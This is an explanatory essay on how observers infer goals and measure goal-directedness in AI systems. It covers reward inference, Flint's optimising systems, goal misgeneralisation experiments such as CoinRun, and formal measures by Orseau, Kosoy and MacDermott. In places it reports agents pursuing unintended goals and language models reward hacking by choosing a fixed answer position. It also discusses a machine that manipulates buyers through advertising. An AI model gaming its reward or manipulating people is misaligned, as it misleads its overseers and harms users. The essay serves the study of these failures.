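People constantly judge what others want and how irrational they are, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call *normative assumptions*, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, but Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would let us infer the rest. It is less clear which assumptions would be appropriate for an AI system, because the ones people share developed for judging other people.

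A common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they make mistakes at random but make serious ones less often. The same model underlies maximum-entropy goal-directedness, a measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour. The model works badly when mistakes are systematic. If the man had a one in four chance of failing to get up each morning, the chance of him failing ten times in a row would be about one in a million. An observer who assumed his mistakes were random would soon conclude that he preferred to sleep.

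Another approach assumes that the observer knows what kind of bias someone has, though not necessarily how strong it is. Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann cite, infer people's preferences together with biases such as *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward's value falls steeply over short delays and more gradually over long ones. Suppose the man divides the value of each reward by one plus the delay in hours. Going back to sleep at six is worth 5, and the benefit of getting up arrives at seven and is worth 8. At ten the previous evening, he values these at 0.56 and 0.8, so he sets the alarm. At six in the morning, he values them at 5 and 4, so he switches it off. One fixed reward function explains both choices. An agent with ordinary discounting would never change its mind like this, because waiting eight hours multiplies both values by the same factor.

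This explanation depends on the assumption about discounting being right, and the man might instead enjoy switching off alarms. Even if the observer is right about the bias, several rewards may still fit the man's behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies which rewards remain indistinguishable when the observer knows that an agent discounts non-exponentially.

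In practice, any simple model of human behaviour will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) consider it practically impossible to capture fully how people's preferences relate to their behaviour, so *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies how wrong a model can be before it leads to the wrong reward. A related post, *Misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, counts a model as robust to a particular error if an observer using it still infers a reward equivalent to the true one.

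A good fit doesn't show that the model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that, with some choice of reward, the model Cao and colleagues used can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. If the agent doesn't choose the way the model assumes, the calculation still produces a well-defined reward, but it may not be the agent's own.

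This matters when the observer can also influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a machine that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products and concludes that they really like the products. The purchases fit a rational buyer whose preferences include the products, but they also fit a buyer with unchanged preferences whose judgement the advertisements have overridden. Correctly identifying someone's irrationality doesn't remove the danger, because a machine that only maximised that person's inferred reward could gain by taking away decisions the person often makes badly.

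More detailed evidence can help in particular cases. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards. She calls his bet. She may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob is unlikely to hold that pair. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he does hold it. These two explanations give her exactly opposite rewards.

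Someone who could read Alice's algorithm might see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called when those chances were high or low. This would work only if the parts of the algorithm meant what they appeared to mean. With a human Alice, it would be easier to watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. But that test assumes that she wants the same thing in both situations and acts sensibly on what she knows.

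## Testing a goal by disturbing the system

When we show Alice her opponent's cards, we change her situation to see how she responds. Flint's 2020 definition of an optimising system relies on the same kind of intervention, but it applies to any physical system and assumes nothing about beliefs or planning. On his definition, an optimising system tends to move into a small *target set* of states from anywhere in a much larger *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way.

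His first example is a program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If someone overwrites the current guess while the program is running, the next steps correct the new number, and the program still gets the right answer. Most programs would crash or print a wrong answer after such a change. A building crew also qualifies, because it will rebuild a wall that someone knocks down overnight.

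Flint also applies the definition to simpler systems:

| System | Disturbance | What happens next | Optimising system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Someone moves the ball up the slope | It rolls back to the bottom | Yes |
| Billiard balls in motion | Someone moves one ball | The balls stop in a different arrangement | No |
| Satellite in orbit | Something nudges the satellite | It follows a different orbit | No |
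| Capped bottle of water | Someone puts a water molecule outside | The molecule stays outside | No |

A reviewer of Flint's essay pointed out that the condition about disturbances is redundant. Moving the ball to another part of the valley is the same as starting it there, so the ball will recover from any disturbance that leaves it inside the basin. An observer can therefore look for a target set by running the system from many starting points, without disturbing it along the way.

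Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball, but a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. The robot makes the system more robust to barriers but also more fragile, because changing a single bit in its memory might stop it working. A slightly different change might make it carry the ball to the top instead, whereas no comparably small change to a ball and a valley would send the ball somewhere else.

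### The bottle cap

Flint took the bottle cap example from Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits it to Abram Demski. Filan used it against definitions that count a system as optimising a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or doing something random. Without its cap, a bottle would lose water through evaporation and spills, so on these definitions the cap optimises for keeping water in the bottle. Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object designed by someone who wanted the water to stay inside.

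He didn't find the example entirely convincing, because Yudkowsky's requirement that no simpler description be available already excludes the cap. His second example was his own liver. Without it he would die and stop earning money, and he could hardly get much richer by having it do something else. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver optimises his bank balance, and more accurate to say that it removes toxins and makes proteins.

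Flint's definition excludes the cap without comparing descriptions. The water is already in the target set, so the basin of attraction is no larger than the target set and nothing moves from one to the other. One commenter objected that the same rule would exclude a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in one position, if the AI stopped pursuing that goal as soon as someone moved a piece.

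Flint rejects the question of whether a person's liver optimises their income. A person earning money is part of an optimising system that includes the rest of the economy, and he thinks asking which organ does the optimising is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. Filan replied that a liver clearly is an optimiser, because it keeps the body's chemistry steady, but he had asked only whether it optimises *income*. Flint's definition can't settle that, because it describes the behaviour of the whole system. An observer who wants to know what an AI system is aiming at, separately from the people and software around it, needs an answer to Filan's kind of question.

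Outcome-based definitions can also miss real optimisers, as Filan noted in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, and a second one would take over if the first failed. Removing the first thermostat would not change the temperature, even though that thermostat controls the heating.

Another commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms and the goal of staying on its bottle. On a kitchen shelf, it would behave exactly like an ordinary cap. The two would behave differently only when someone tried to take them off, because the superintelligent cap could resist far more kinds of interference.

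### A hundred starts

Suppose a system has 100 states and an observer runs it once from each. If every run ends in one of the same four states, the number of possible states has shrunk by a factor of 25, a contraction of log₂ (100/4), or about 4.6 bits. If the runs end in 95 different states, the observer can still call all 95 "the target" after watching, but the contraction is then only log₂ (100/95), or about 0.07 bits, which is almost no evidence of a goal.

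A little contraction is to be expected by chance. If each run ended in a state picked at random, several runs would coincide and the 100 runs would reach only about 63 different states, which is already a contraction of 0.66 bits. Ending in just four would be extraordinary. We can see how extraordinary by making the same deduction as for an observer who chooses the best of N orderings:

| | One run | 100 runs ending in 4 states | 100 runs ending in 95 states |
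|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence if the observer had named the set beforehand | 6.6 bits | 464 bits | 7.4 bits |
| Deduction for choosing a set of that size afterwards | 6.6 bits | 22 bits | 26 bits |
| Remainder | 0 | 442 bits | −19 bits |

The deduction for the four states is 22 bits because there are about 3.9 million ways to choose four states from 100. The observer pays it only once, while every run adds another 4.6 bits of evidence. With a single run, the deduction cancels the evidence completely, as it did for retrofitted orderings. (Choosing the size of the set afterwards as well would cost at most another 6.6 bits.)

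The participant who told Flint that target sets were as easy to retrofit as orderings had something like the 95 states in mind. The participant wrote that the target set could be "all the directions the system might fly off in", but accepted that requiring a small set would prevent this. The participant suggested that this requirement had the same effect as requiring a simple utility function. The peaks of a simple utility function could serve as a small target set, and a small target set could be turned into a simple utility function that rises towards it.

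Flint doubted that simplicity was the right requirement, because the simplest utility function gives every state the same value and so allows a system to wander anywhere. He thought the function should have peaks that attract the system from a wide area that includes its starting state. A function can meet this requirement without being simple. For example, four states with nothing in common form a small set with no short description, but 100 runs can provide more than enough evidence to justify the 22 bits needed to name them.

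Ngo preferred utility functions because some goals have no end state. For example, someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will always try to go faster, so no set of states can serve as the target. Flint replied that every system would qualify under some ordering.

Ngo wasn't sure this was true. He asked Flint to imagine a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. Nothing happens, and if someone moves the rock out of the box, nothing happens then either. Between disturbances the rock, like the table that stands in the same place all day, scores zero on every ordering. The observer could say that all states are equally good, but that is equivalent to putting every state in the target set. Flint agreed, and began to think that an ordering could work if he had a measure of how tightly the system's movement was constrained, which would have to give zero to a constant utility function.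 He asked Ngo whether he knew of such a measure, and the question remained open.

### Choosing the disturbances and the states

Ngo also pointed out that a tiny disturbance can end all optimisation, as when someone flicks the switch that turns off a powerful AI system. The same system might survive much larger disturbances elsewhere, such as the collapse of a bridge. He argued that to measure the size of disturbances usefully, we would already need to know which parts of the system do the optimising. This was one reason he wanted to define optimisation by the computation a system performs.

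Flint asks which kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how large they can be. A self-driving car may cope with someone moving it to another part of the road, but not with someone changing critical parts of its memory. This approach avoids the need to put every disturbance on one scale, but someone still has to choose which kinds to test.

Whether a system passes the test can depend on how the observer describes it and its target. A physicist's comments, which a colleague shared beneath the essay, imply that even the satellite is an optimising system if the target is "scorched wreckage on the Earth's surface". Air resistance gradually slows a satellite in a low orbit until it falls, so it still ends up there after almost any nudge. If engineers add a rocket that corrects the orbit, the satellite returns to its orbit. Air resistance is part of the optimising system in the first description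 and a disturbance in the second. An observer who hasn't been told the target could pick whichever description makes the satellite look more purposeful.

The size of a set also depends on how the observer describes the states. A program that keeps setting an eight-bit variable to zero reduces 256 possible values to one, so it scores 8 bits. With a 64-bit variable it scores 64 bits, although the task is no harder. Another commenter noted that an observer could make any system look powerful by adding dummy variables that return to zero after every step. The commenter suggested using Occam's razor to choose the description, but worried that observers would still disagree, as they do about description length when they use different languages.

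Only part of an isolated system can contract to a smaller set of states, so any description in which the system contracts must leave something out. A ball in a valley, for example, reaches a small target set only if the description omits the heat that the ball transfers to the ground. Few people would object to tracking the ball's position and ignoring the heat. It is much less obvious which details to track in a large neural network, or in hundreds of AI agents sending one another messages.

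Even when people agree on the disturbances and the states, the definition includes systems that nobody would call agents. Flint accepted that a black hole in a galaxy qualifies, and said his definition was therefore not yet a good account of agency. The reviewer who called the disturbance condition redundant thought the definition left out learning. An agent can reach its goal in many different environments without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas a ball reaches the bottom of the valley only if the valley has the right shape.

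### Moving the coin

An experimenter can use that difference by changing an agent's environment and watching where it goes. This works best when the change separates two goals that previously led to the same behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) report what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that simply stopped acting competently after the change would not count.

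Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game where the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right during training, next to a wall. The researchers trained a neural network for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a few of them. They then placed the coin at random. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

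Counting coins would not have revealed this, because the agent often runs into the coin on its way to the end of the level. In a later repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. The difference could have come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. When the researchers watched the trained agent play, they saw it run straight past the coin.

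"Move right" was a goal fitted to the agent's behaviour after the fact, and Langosco and colleagues recognised that other goals might fit the same behaviour. The agent could have been heading for the wall at the end, for example. They tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept going right, which is strong evidence against the wall being its goal.

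Agents of this type have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the actor's training. In the same test, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference to them. The actor had therefore learned neither the designers' goal nor the one implied by the critic's estimates. The goal attributed to the agent would have depended on which part the researchers examined.

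Three other experiments separated different pairs of goals:

- Researchers trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner.
- Another agent learned to find a yellow line. Offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where it had to cross the line to get there. Colour had mattered more than shape.
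- A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

In the second case, an observer learns little about the agent from the word "wrong". Nothing in the training favoured lines over yellow things, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers meant the agent to look for lines. The behaviour is good evidence of what the agent will do with another yellow gem, whatever the designers intended.

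Langosco and colleagues compared the problem to the one Amin and Singh had studied in inferring rewards, and varied environments helped with both. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could also cope with coins elsewhere.

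### Rare situations that separate two goals

The CoinRun experiment is old and used a small network, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it to illustrate goal misgeneralisation. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger follow-up in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. As well as testing agents after training, they varied how often the training levels separated the intended goal from a rival, from one level in 100,000 to one in ten.

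They also proved that rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 point per level, and the cheese is in the corner of the maze in 99% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. If training can only get within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce this agent, which will fail whenever the cheese is somewhere else.

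Ordinary training on randomly chosen levels gave much the results the proof suggests. In the cheese maze and a version of the keys-and-chests game, agents pursued the rival goal until about 10% of training levels separated the two goals. In a third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough to stop them pursuing it. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game.

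The alternative is to look for levels where the agent's regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is largest. An agent that always goes to the corner has little regret when the cheese is there, but may have almost a full point of regret when the cheese is elsewhere. A second program, the adversary, finds high-regret levels and makes the agent practise them more often. The researchers proved that if an agent's worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible, it can't misgeneralise badly on any level the adversary can choose.

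This worked at 1% in the cheese maze with every version of the adversary tested. The most advanced version could edit levels and calculate the best possible score exactly, and it protected agents in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. Exact calculation is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks. When the level-editing adversary had to estimate the best score in the keys-and-chests game, it did worse than ordinary random training. If no training level separated the goals, the adversary could help only by editing a level into one that did.

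The method doesn't require anyone to guess the rival goal, because the adversary looks for levels where the agent scores badly for any reason. But it needs a reliable score for the intended goal, even in rare levels, so it suits designers who want to instil a goal they can already state. An observer who has only the finished agent and no agreed goal can't calculate the agent's regret, and has to think of the rival goals in order to tell them apart.

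Researchers have since reproduced the problem in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Choosing A earned the same rewards as choosing the correct answer, and the models came to pursue the position. Further training without the bias reversed the change, but unevenly. The researchers had planted the rival goal themselves, so they knew that moving the correct answer would expose it. With a model trained on a large mixture of text and tasks, an observer would first have to work out what else had coincided with success. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that when training is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, it may produce an agent that competently pursues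 the unintended one in new situations.

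## Measures of goal-directedness that infer the goal

The experiments with coins and cheese worked because someone had already thought of two goals to tell apart. An observer of an unfamiliar system may not have two such goals in mind. Several researchers have therefore proposed formulas that find which of a set of candidate goals best explains a system's behaviour, and score how well it does so. Because the goal is selected after the fact, such a formula needs some way to prevent a goal retrofitted to the behaviour from always scoring best.

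### The intentional stance

These proposals build on Dennett's view that attributing goals is a method of prediction. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, contrast two of the strategies he describes. An observer who takes the *physical stance* predicts a thing's behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever its beliefs and desires call for. On this view, the observer is entitled to attribute goals to anything the intentional stance predicts better than the alternatives, whatever is going on inside it.

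A stone is a poor candidate for having a goal, because Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola and a desire to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its mechanism ("if the room is too cold, start heating") and its goal ("keep the room near the chosen temperature") are about equally simple to describe. Orseau and colleagues give a much stronger candidate, the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. The network plays well even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but its goal takes only a few words to state.

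Good predictions don't justify attributing a goal if a simpler account makes the same predictions, which is why Yudkowsky doesn't say that a coin that always lands heads wants to land heads. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he adds that the attribution must improve the observer's predictions by more than the amount of evidence needed to establish that an optimiser exists and to work out its goal and power.

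A goal is rarely shorter to describe than the result of a single task, as Yudkowsky pointed out in the discussion of the essay, but it can be when it accounts for many different results. If a chess program wins a thousand games, they may end in a thousand different positions, and "it checkmates its opponent" is much shorter than a list of those positions.

### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues use a calculation to choose between stances. They call a system a *device* if the observer describes it by a rule that maps its past inputs and actions directly to its next action, and an *agent* if the observer describes it by a reward function that it tries to maximise. Anything can be described either way, so they compare how probable each description makes the observed behaviour.

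The observer supplies a record of the system's inputs and outputs, a set of possible devices, a set of possible goals and a model of the environment. Each device gives the recorded behaviour some probability. So does each goal, once the observer has worked out which actions would serve it best and allowed for occasional mistakes. This is inverse reinforcement learning, except that the output is the probability that the system is an agent at all. Averaging over the devices, weighted by their priors, gives a probability M_d for the whole record. Averaging over the goals gives M_g. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

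P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

To test this, Orseau and colleagues moved an object around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They considered four possible goals, one for each balloon. Their devices reacted only to the object's last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which still allows about 280 trillion rules. The odds in the table follow from the probabilities they report.

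| Behaviour | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Makes 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is better evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one. The direct route was simple enough for a device to produce fairly easily. The blue balloon was hard to reach, and that difficulty outweighed the wasted steps.

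The result for random moves is misleading on its own. If each of 100 moves is guessed at random from four options, any sequence has a probability of about e⁻¹³⁹. The observed sequence was less probable than that under both descriptions, at about e⁻¹⁴² for the devices and e⁻¹⁴⁴ for the agents. The formula still favours the device because it is based on the assumption that one of the two descriptions is right.

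The experiment allowed only the four balloons as goals, so the observer could not choose a goal constructed afterwards to fit the behaviour. In a more general version, the observer considers every reward function that a program can specify and gives a program of ℓ bits a prior of 2⁻ˡ. A reward for doing exactly what the system did takes about as many bits to specify as the behaviour itself, so explaining the behaviour by that reward has no advantage over describing the system as a device that follows the same rule.

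This version makes it hard to identify genuine agents as agents. If the devices also include every program, one of them contains a planner and the agent's goal, and it behaves exactly as the agent does. Its description is longer than the agent's only by the length of the planner, so the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed a fixed limit, however much evidence there is.

Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time as well as length, which gives a device that plans a large penalty. But the agent description has no penalty for planning, so almost everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal, from ℓ bits to 2ℓ. If a behaviour takes 100 bits to write down, either as a rule or as a reward for following the rule, the retrofitted reward's penalty is then 100 bits larger than the rule's, before counting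 the device's computing time. They offer the doubling only as an example, and a different multiplier would move the line between agents and devices.

### Subtracting the cost of the goal

Kosoy proposed a measure that deals with retrofitted goals more directly. It applies to a policy, π, and searches over pairs consisting of a utility function U and a set of beliefs about the environment, ζ. For each pair, it compares the cost of achieving what π achieves with the cost of stating the goal and the beliefs:

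g(π) = max over U and ζ of [C_min − C(U) − D(ζ)].

C(U) is the complexity of the utility function. D(ζ) measures how far the beliefs depart from a reference prior that favours simple environments. C_min is the complexity of the simplest policy that achieves at least as much expected utility as π under those beliefs. A high score means the goal is simple to specify, but only a complex policy can pursue it as well as π does.

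Suppose it takes 5,000 bits to state the rules of Go and the aim of winning, and another 1,000 to state the beliefs. If every policy that plays as well as the system takes at least a million bits to state, the system scores at least 994,000. The robot that just twitches scores about zero, because a very short policy produces the same twitches.

Now suppose an observer gives the Go program Shah's utility function, U_π, which awards 1 for whatever π does. Comparing the policy with itself shows that this gains nothing:

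1. The policy π does at least as well as itself, so the cheapest policy that does as well costs no more than π. Therefore C_min ≤ C(π).
2. A program for U_π needs only a short addition to become a program for π, namely "take whichever action earns 1". If the addition costs c, then C(π) ≤ C(U_π) + c.
3. Together these give C_min − C(U_π) ≤ c. Subtracting D(ζ), which can't be negative, leaves a score of at most c.

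The observer could instead encode the policy in the system's beliefs, by supposing that the system expects a catastrophe if it ever departs from π. That makes D(ζ) large, which cancels the gain in the same way. A participant in the discussion objected that any policy can be represented as maximising a reward with only a small overhead. Kosoy agreed, but replied that a high score requires the policy to be much more complex to describe than the reward, which this construction never achieves.

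If we fix the goal and the beliefs, C_min corresponds to Yudkowsky's bits of optimisation, with policies in place of outcomes and simpler policies treated as more probable. Subtracting the complexity of the goal corresponds to subtracting K(R) from the score on an ordering. The measure also excludes a reversed goal, which simplicity alone could not do. If a strong Go player's goal were to lose, almost any policy would do at least as well as the player's, including some very simple ones, so the score for that goal would be negative. This works only because the definition assumes that the system is good at achieving its goal.

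This measure can't define complexity as description length alone, at least if the beliefs are computable. "The best policy for U, given ζ" is itself a short description of the best policy, so no such policy could be much more complex than its goal and beliefs. Kosoy's first version therefore also counted the time and memory that a program needs to prepare the policy and that the policy needs to run. Kosoy later found that description length is enough if the beliefs can be close to a reference prior that no program can compute, because the short description is then no longer a program that anyone could run.

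Kosoy defined the score but left open how hard it would be to calculate, so nobody can yet apply it to a real system. A comment on *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, which concerns Kosoy's research programme, raises another possible difficulty for a related measure of agency: explicit optimisation algorithms tend to be short, so some very agent-like programs may get low scores.

It is also unclear how far a high score identifies the goal. Kosoy conjectured that if two goals both explain a sufficiently intelligent policy, acting perfectly on one would serve the other almost as well. This would have made Armstrong and Mindermann's result less of a problem, since a machine could help someone without knowing exactly which goal they had. Kosoy later thought the formal statement was false, though another version might be true.

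### Comparing a goal with chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*. It is how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system pursues a particular utility function than by guessing at random. The measure does not compare the goal with a rival explanation.

The observer needs a policy or a record of its behaviour, a utility function, and enough access to the environment to find out how other policies would do there. Since a system may pursue a goal badly, the observer considers every level of success and takes the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision, this policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is zero, it chooses at random. As β rises, it chooses the best action more and more reliably,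 and when β is negative it prefers the worse ones. The measure is

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ (log π_β(action) − log(1/n))],

where n is the number of actions available, the sum covers all the decisions, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

In the paper's simplest example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best value of β gives that move a probability of 80%. The average logarithm of the probabilities assigned to the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, or one bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always *avoids* the cheese also scores 0.69, so the number doesn't show whether the mouse wants it. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score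 negative for policies that do worse than random would fix this.

Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. A system can't score above zero for a utility it has no influence over. But the maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, so scores from long and short tasks can't be compared directly.

If the observer doesn't know the goal, the measure takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. For example, the observer might suspect that a program recommending videos is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. The observer could then consider every utility function that depends on those preferences and check whether any of them predicts the program's recommendations.

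MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff along the top edge. In one experiment they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and measured the goal-directedness of the best policy for each size. To infer a goal, they searched for the best-scoring utility function that a small neural network could represent.

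| Squares in the goal | Score with the true reward | Score with an inferred utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Scores computed with the true reward mostly fall as the goal region grows, because more policies then do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. The inferred scores stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the true reward does. The measure works as intended here, but an observer who assumed the inferred utility function was the agent's goal would be wrong about the reward that produced the policy.

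The first row shows a different problem. The inferred utility scores lower than the true reward, though it should score at least about as well if the network can represent something close to that reward. The search improves a utility function step by step and can get stuck before reaching the best one, so the score it finds is only a lower limit on the best score.

In another experiment, agents followed the best policy except for some random moves. With 10% random moves, the score was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for an inferred utility. With 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90%, both were close to zero. The gap at 10% is probably large because, in the model, an agent avoids its worst mistakes, whereas these agents were as likely to move randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else.

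### When any utility function is allowed

Unlike Kosoy's measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness has no penalty for complicated goals. An unrestricted class of utility functions includes U_π. With U_π, the model's predictions of a deterministic policy become perfect as β grows, so log π_β(action) rises to zero at every step and the policy gets the maximum score. The twitching robot would score 0.69 for each choice between left and right, the same as the mouse that always gets the cheese.

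MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing what the utility may depend on and leaving out the system's own actions. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse that always goes left scores zero for utilities that depend on getting the cheese, but 0.69 for those that depend on its own movements. They say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little for the same reason.

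Excluding actions from the utility function isn't always enough, because states can include a record of them. If each state includes the time and every move leads to a different place, a utility function over states can reward each step of any path. Time-stamped states make a retrofitted ordering possible in the same way. Penalising complicated utility functions, which MacDermott and colleagues mention as an alternative, would help. Too narrow a class of utility functions causes the opposite error, since a system that pursues a goal nobody thought to include may score close to zero.

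Even a well-chosen class may not distinguish a system's final goal from the means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence a distant outcome only through some intermediate one, it scores at least as high on the intermediate outcome. An agent that is working towards something next week must therefore also appear to be working towards something tomorrow. This lets an observer detect that the agent has a goal without waiting a week, but makes it harder to identify the goal, because the agent may score highest on a step along the way.

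### How much depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen, not a property the system has on its own. They follow Dennett in accepting that several descriptions in terms of goals can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context.

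Part of their argument concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. A formula can compare only the goals someone has put into it, and it does not determine how detailed those goals should be.

One of Orseau and colleagues' experiments shows how much the choice of candidates can matter. The object on the grid headed towards one balloon, then turned away and went to the green one. If the observer considers only agents that keep one goal throughout, these movements favour the device description by about a trillion to one. If agents can change goals along the way, the same movements favour the agent description by about 700 trillion to one.

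Other examples are weaker objections. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, and suggest that whether it counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how we formalise the situation. But if utility depends only on ending up there, every policy achieves the same utility, so the most random policy that achieves it is to move at random, and every possible mouse scores zero. They also object that a mouse in a grid without cheese is as goal-directed towards cheese as it could be, since zero is the only possible score. That is true, but zero still seems the right score.

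The example of two mice racing for the same cheese is harder to handle. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, so neither can treat the other as part of a fixed environment. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can represent such situations, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit because many AI systems now work alongside people and other AI systems.

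The best reply to the general objection is that a verdict can depend on the observer's models without being arbitrary. Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative and their probabilities subjective, but two observers with different models can still compare how well each predicted the same behaviour. In the experiment with the change of goal, the whole path was about 700 trillion times more probable under the agents that could switch goals than under the devices, even though the agents' probability was divided among many possible sequences of goals. An observer who had considered only fixed goals would have a strong reason to adopt the model that allows switching. Predicting new behaviour would be an even stricter test.

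Experiments can also address many of the questions about detail. For example, Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would chase a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, or go for cheese it could eat only later. *Agency from a causal perspective* describes a more systematic version, in which an experimenter changes how part of the environment works and checks whether the system adapts. If Mr Jones waters his lawn to keep the grass healthy, he should use the sprinkler differently when the grass is replaced with a kind that needs less water. Whether he adapts is a fact about Mr Jones, although the experimenter has to choose which changes to try.

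This approach still depends partly on the observer. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an earlier method for discovering agents in this way requires someone to label certain variables as the mechanisms that govern others. The method identifies the mouse as an agent only when given these labels, even though the causal relationships are the same without them. Their own measure avoids such labels but covers only the situations that the system encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and spend the rest of their time in different places.

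Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. They propose watching agents interact without first deciding what the agents' goals are. They would do this in realistic simulations, since letting a dangerous system loose to see what it does would be irresponsible. They acknowledge that people keep finding new uses for AI agents, so a simulation based on present uses may miss later ones. An observer would also have to decide which patterns to look for and when they are worrying enough to act on.

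## Looking for goals inside the system

Most of these measures depend only on what a system does, so two systems that always behave alike get the same score. Ngo wanted to define optimisation by computation instead. As a first attempt, he called an agent an optimiser if it plans towards some goal using abstractions. He preferred this vague definition to a precise one that described the wrong thing. Altair also suggests looking inside a system, to check whether it stores a criterion, whether it can sense the world around it, and whether its actions depend on what it senses.

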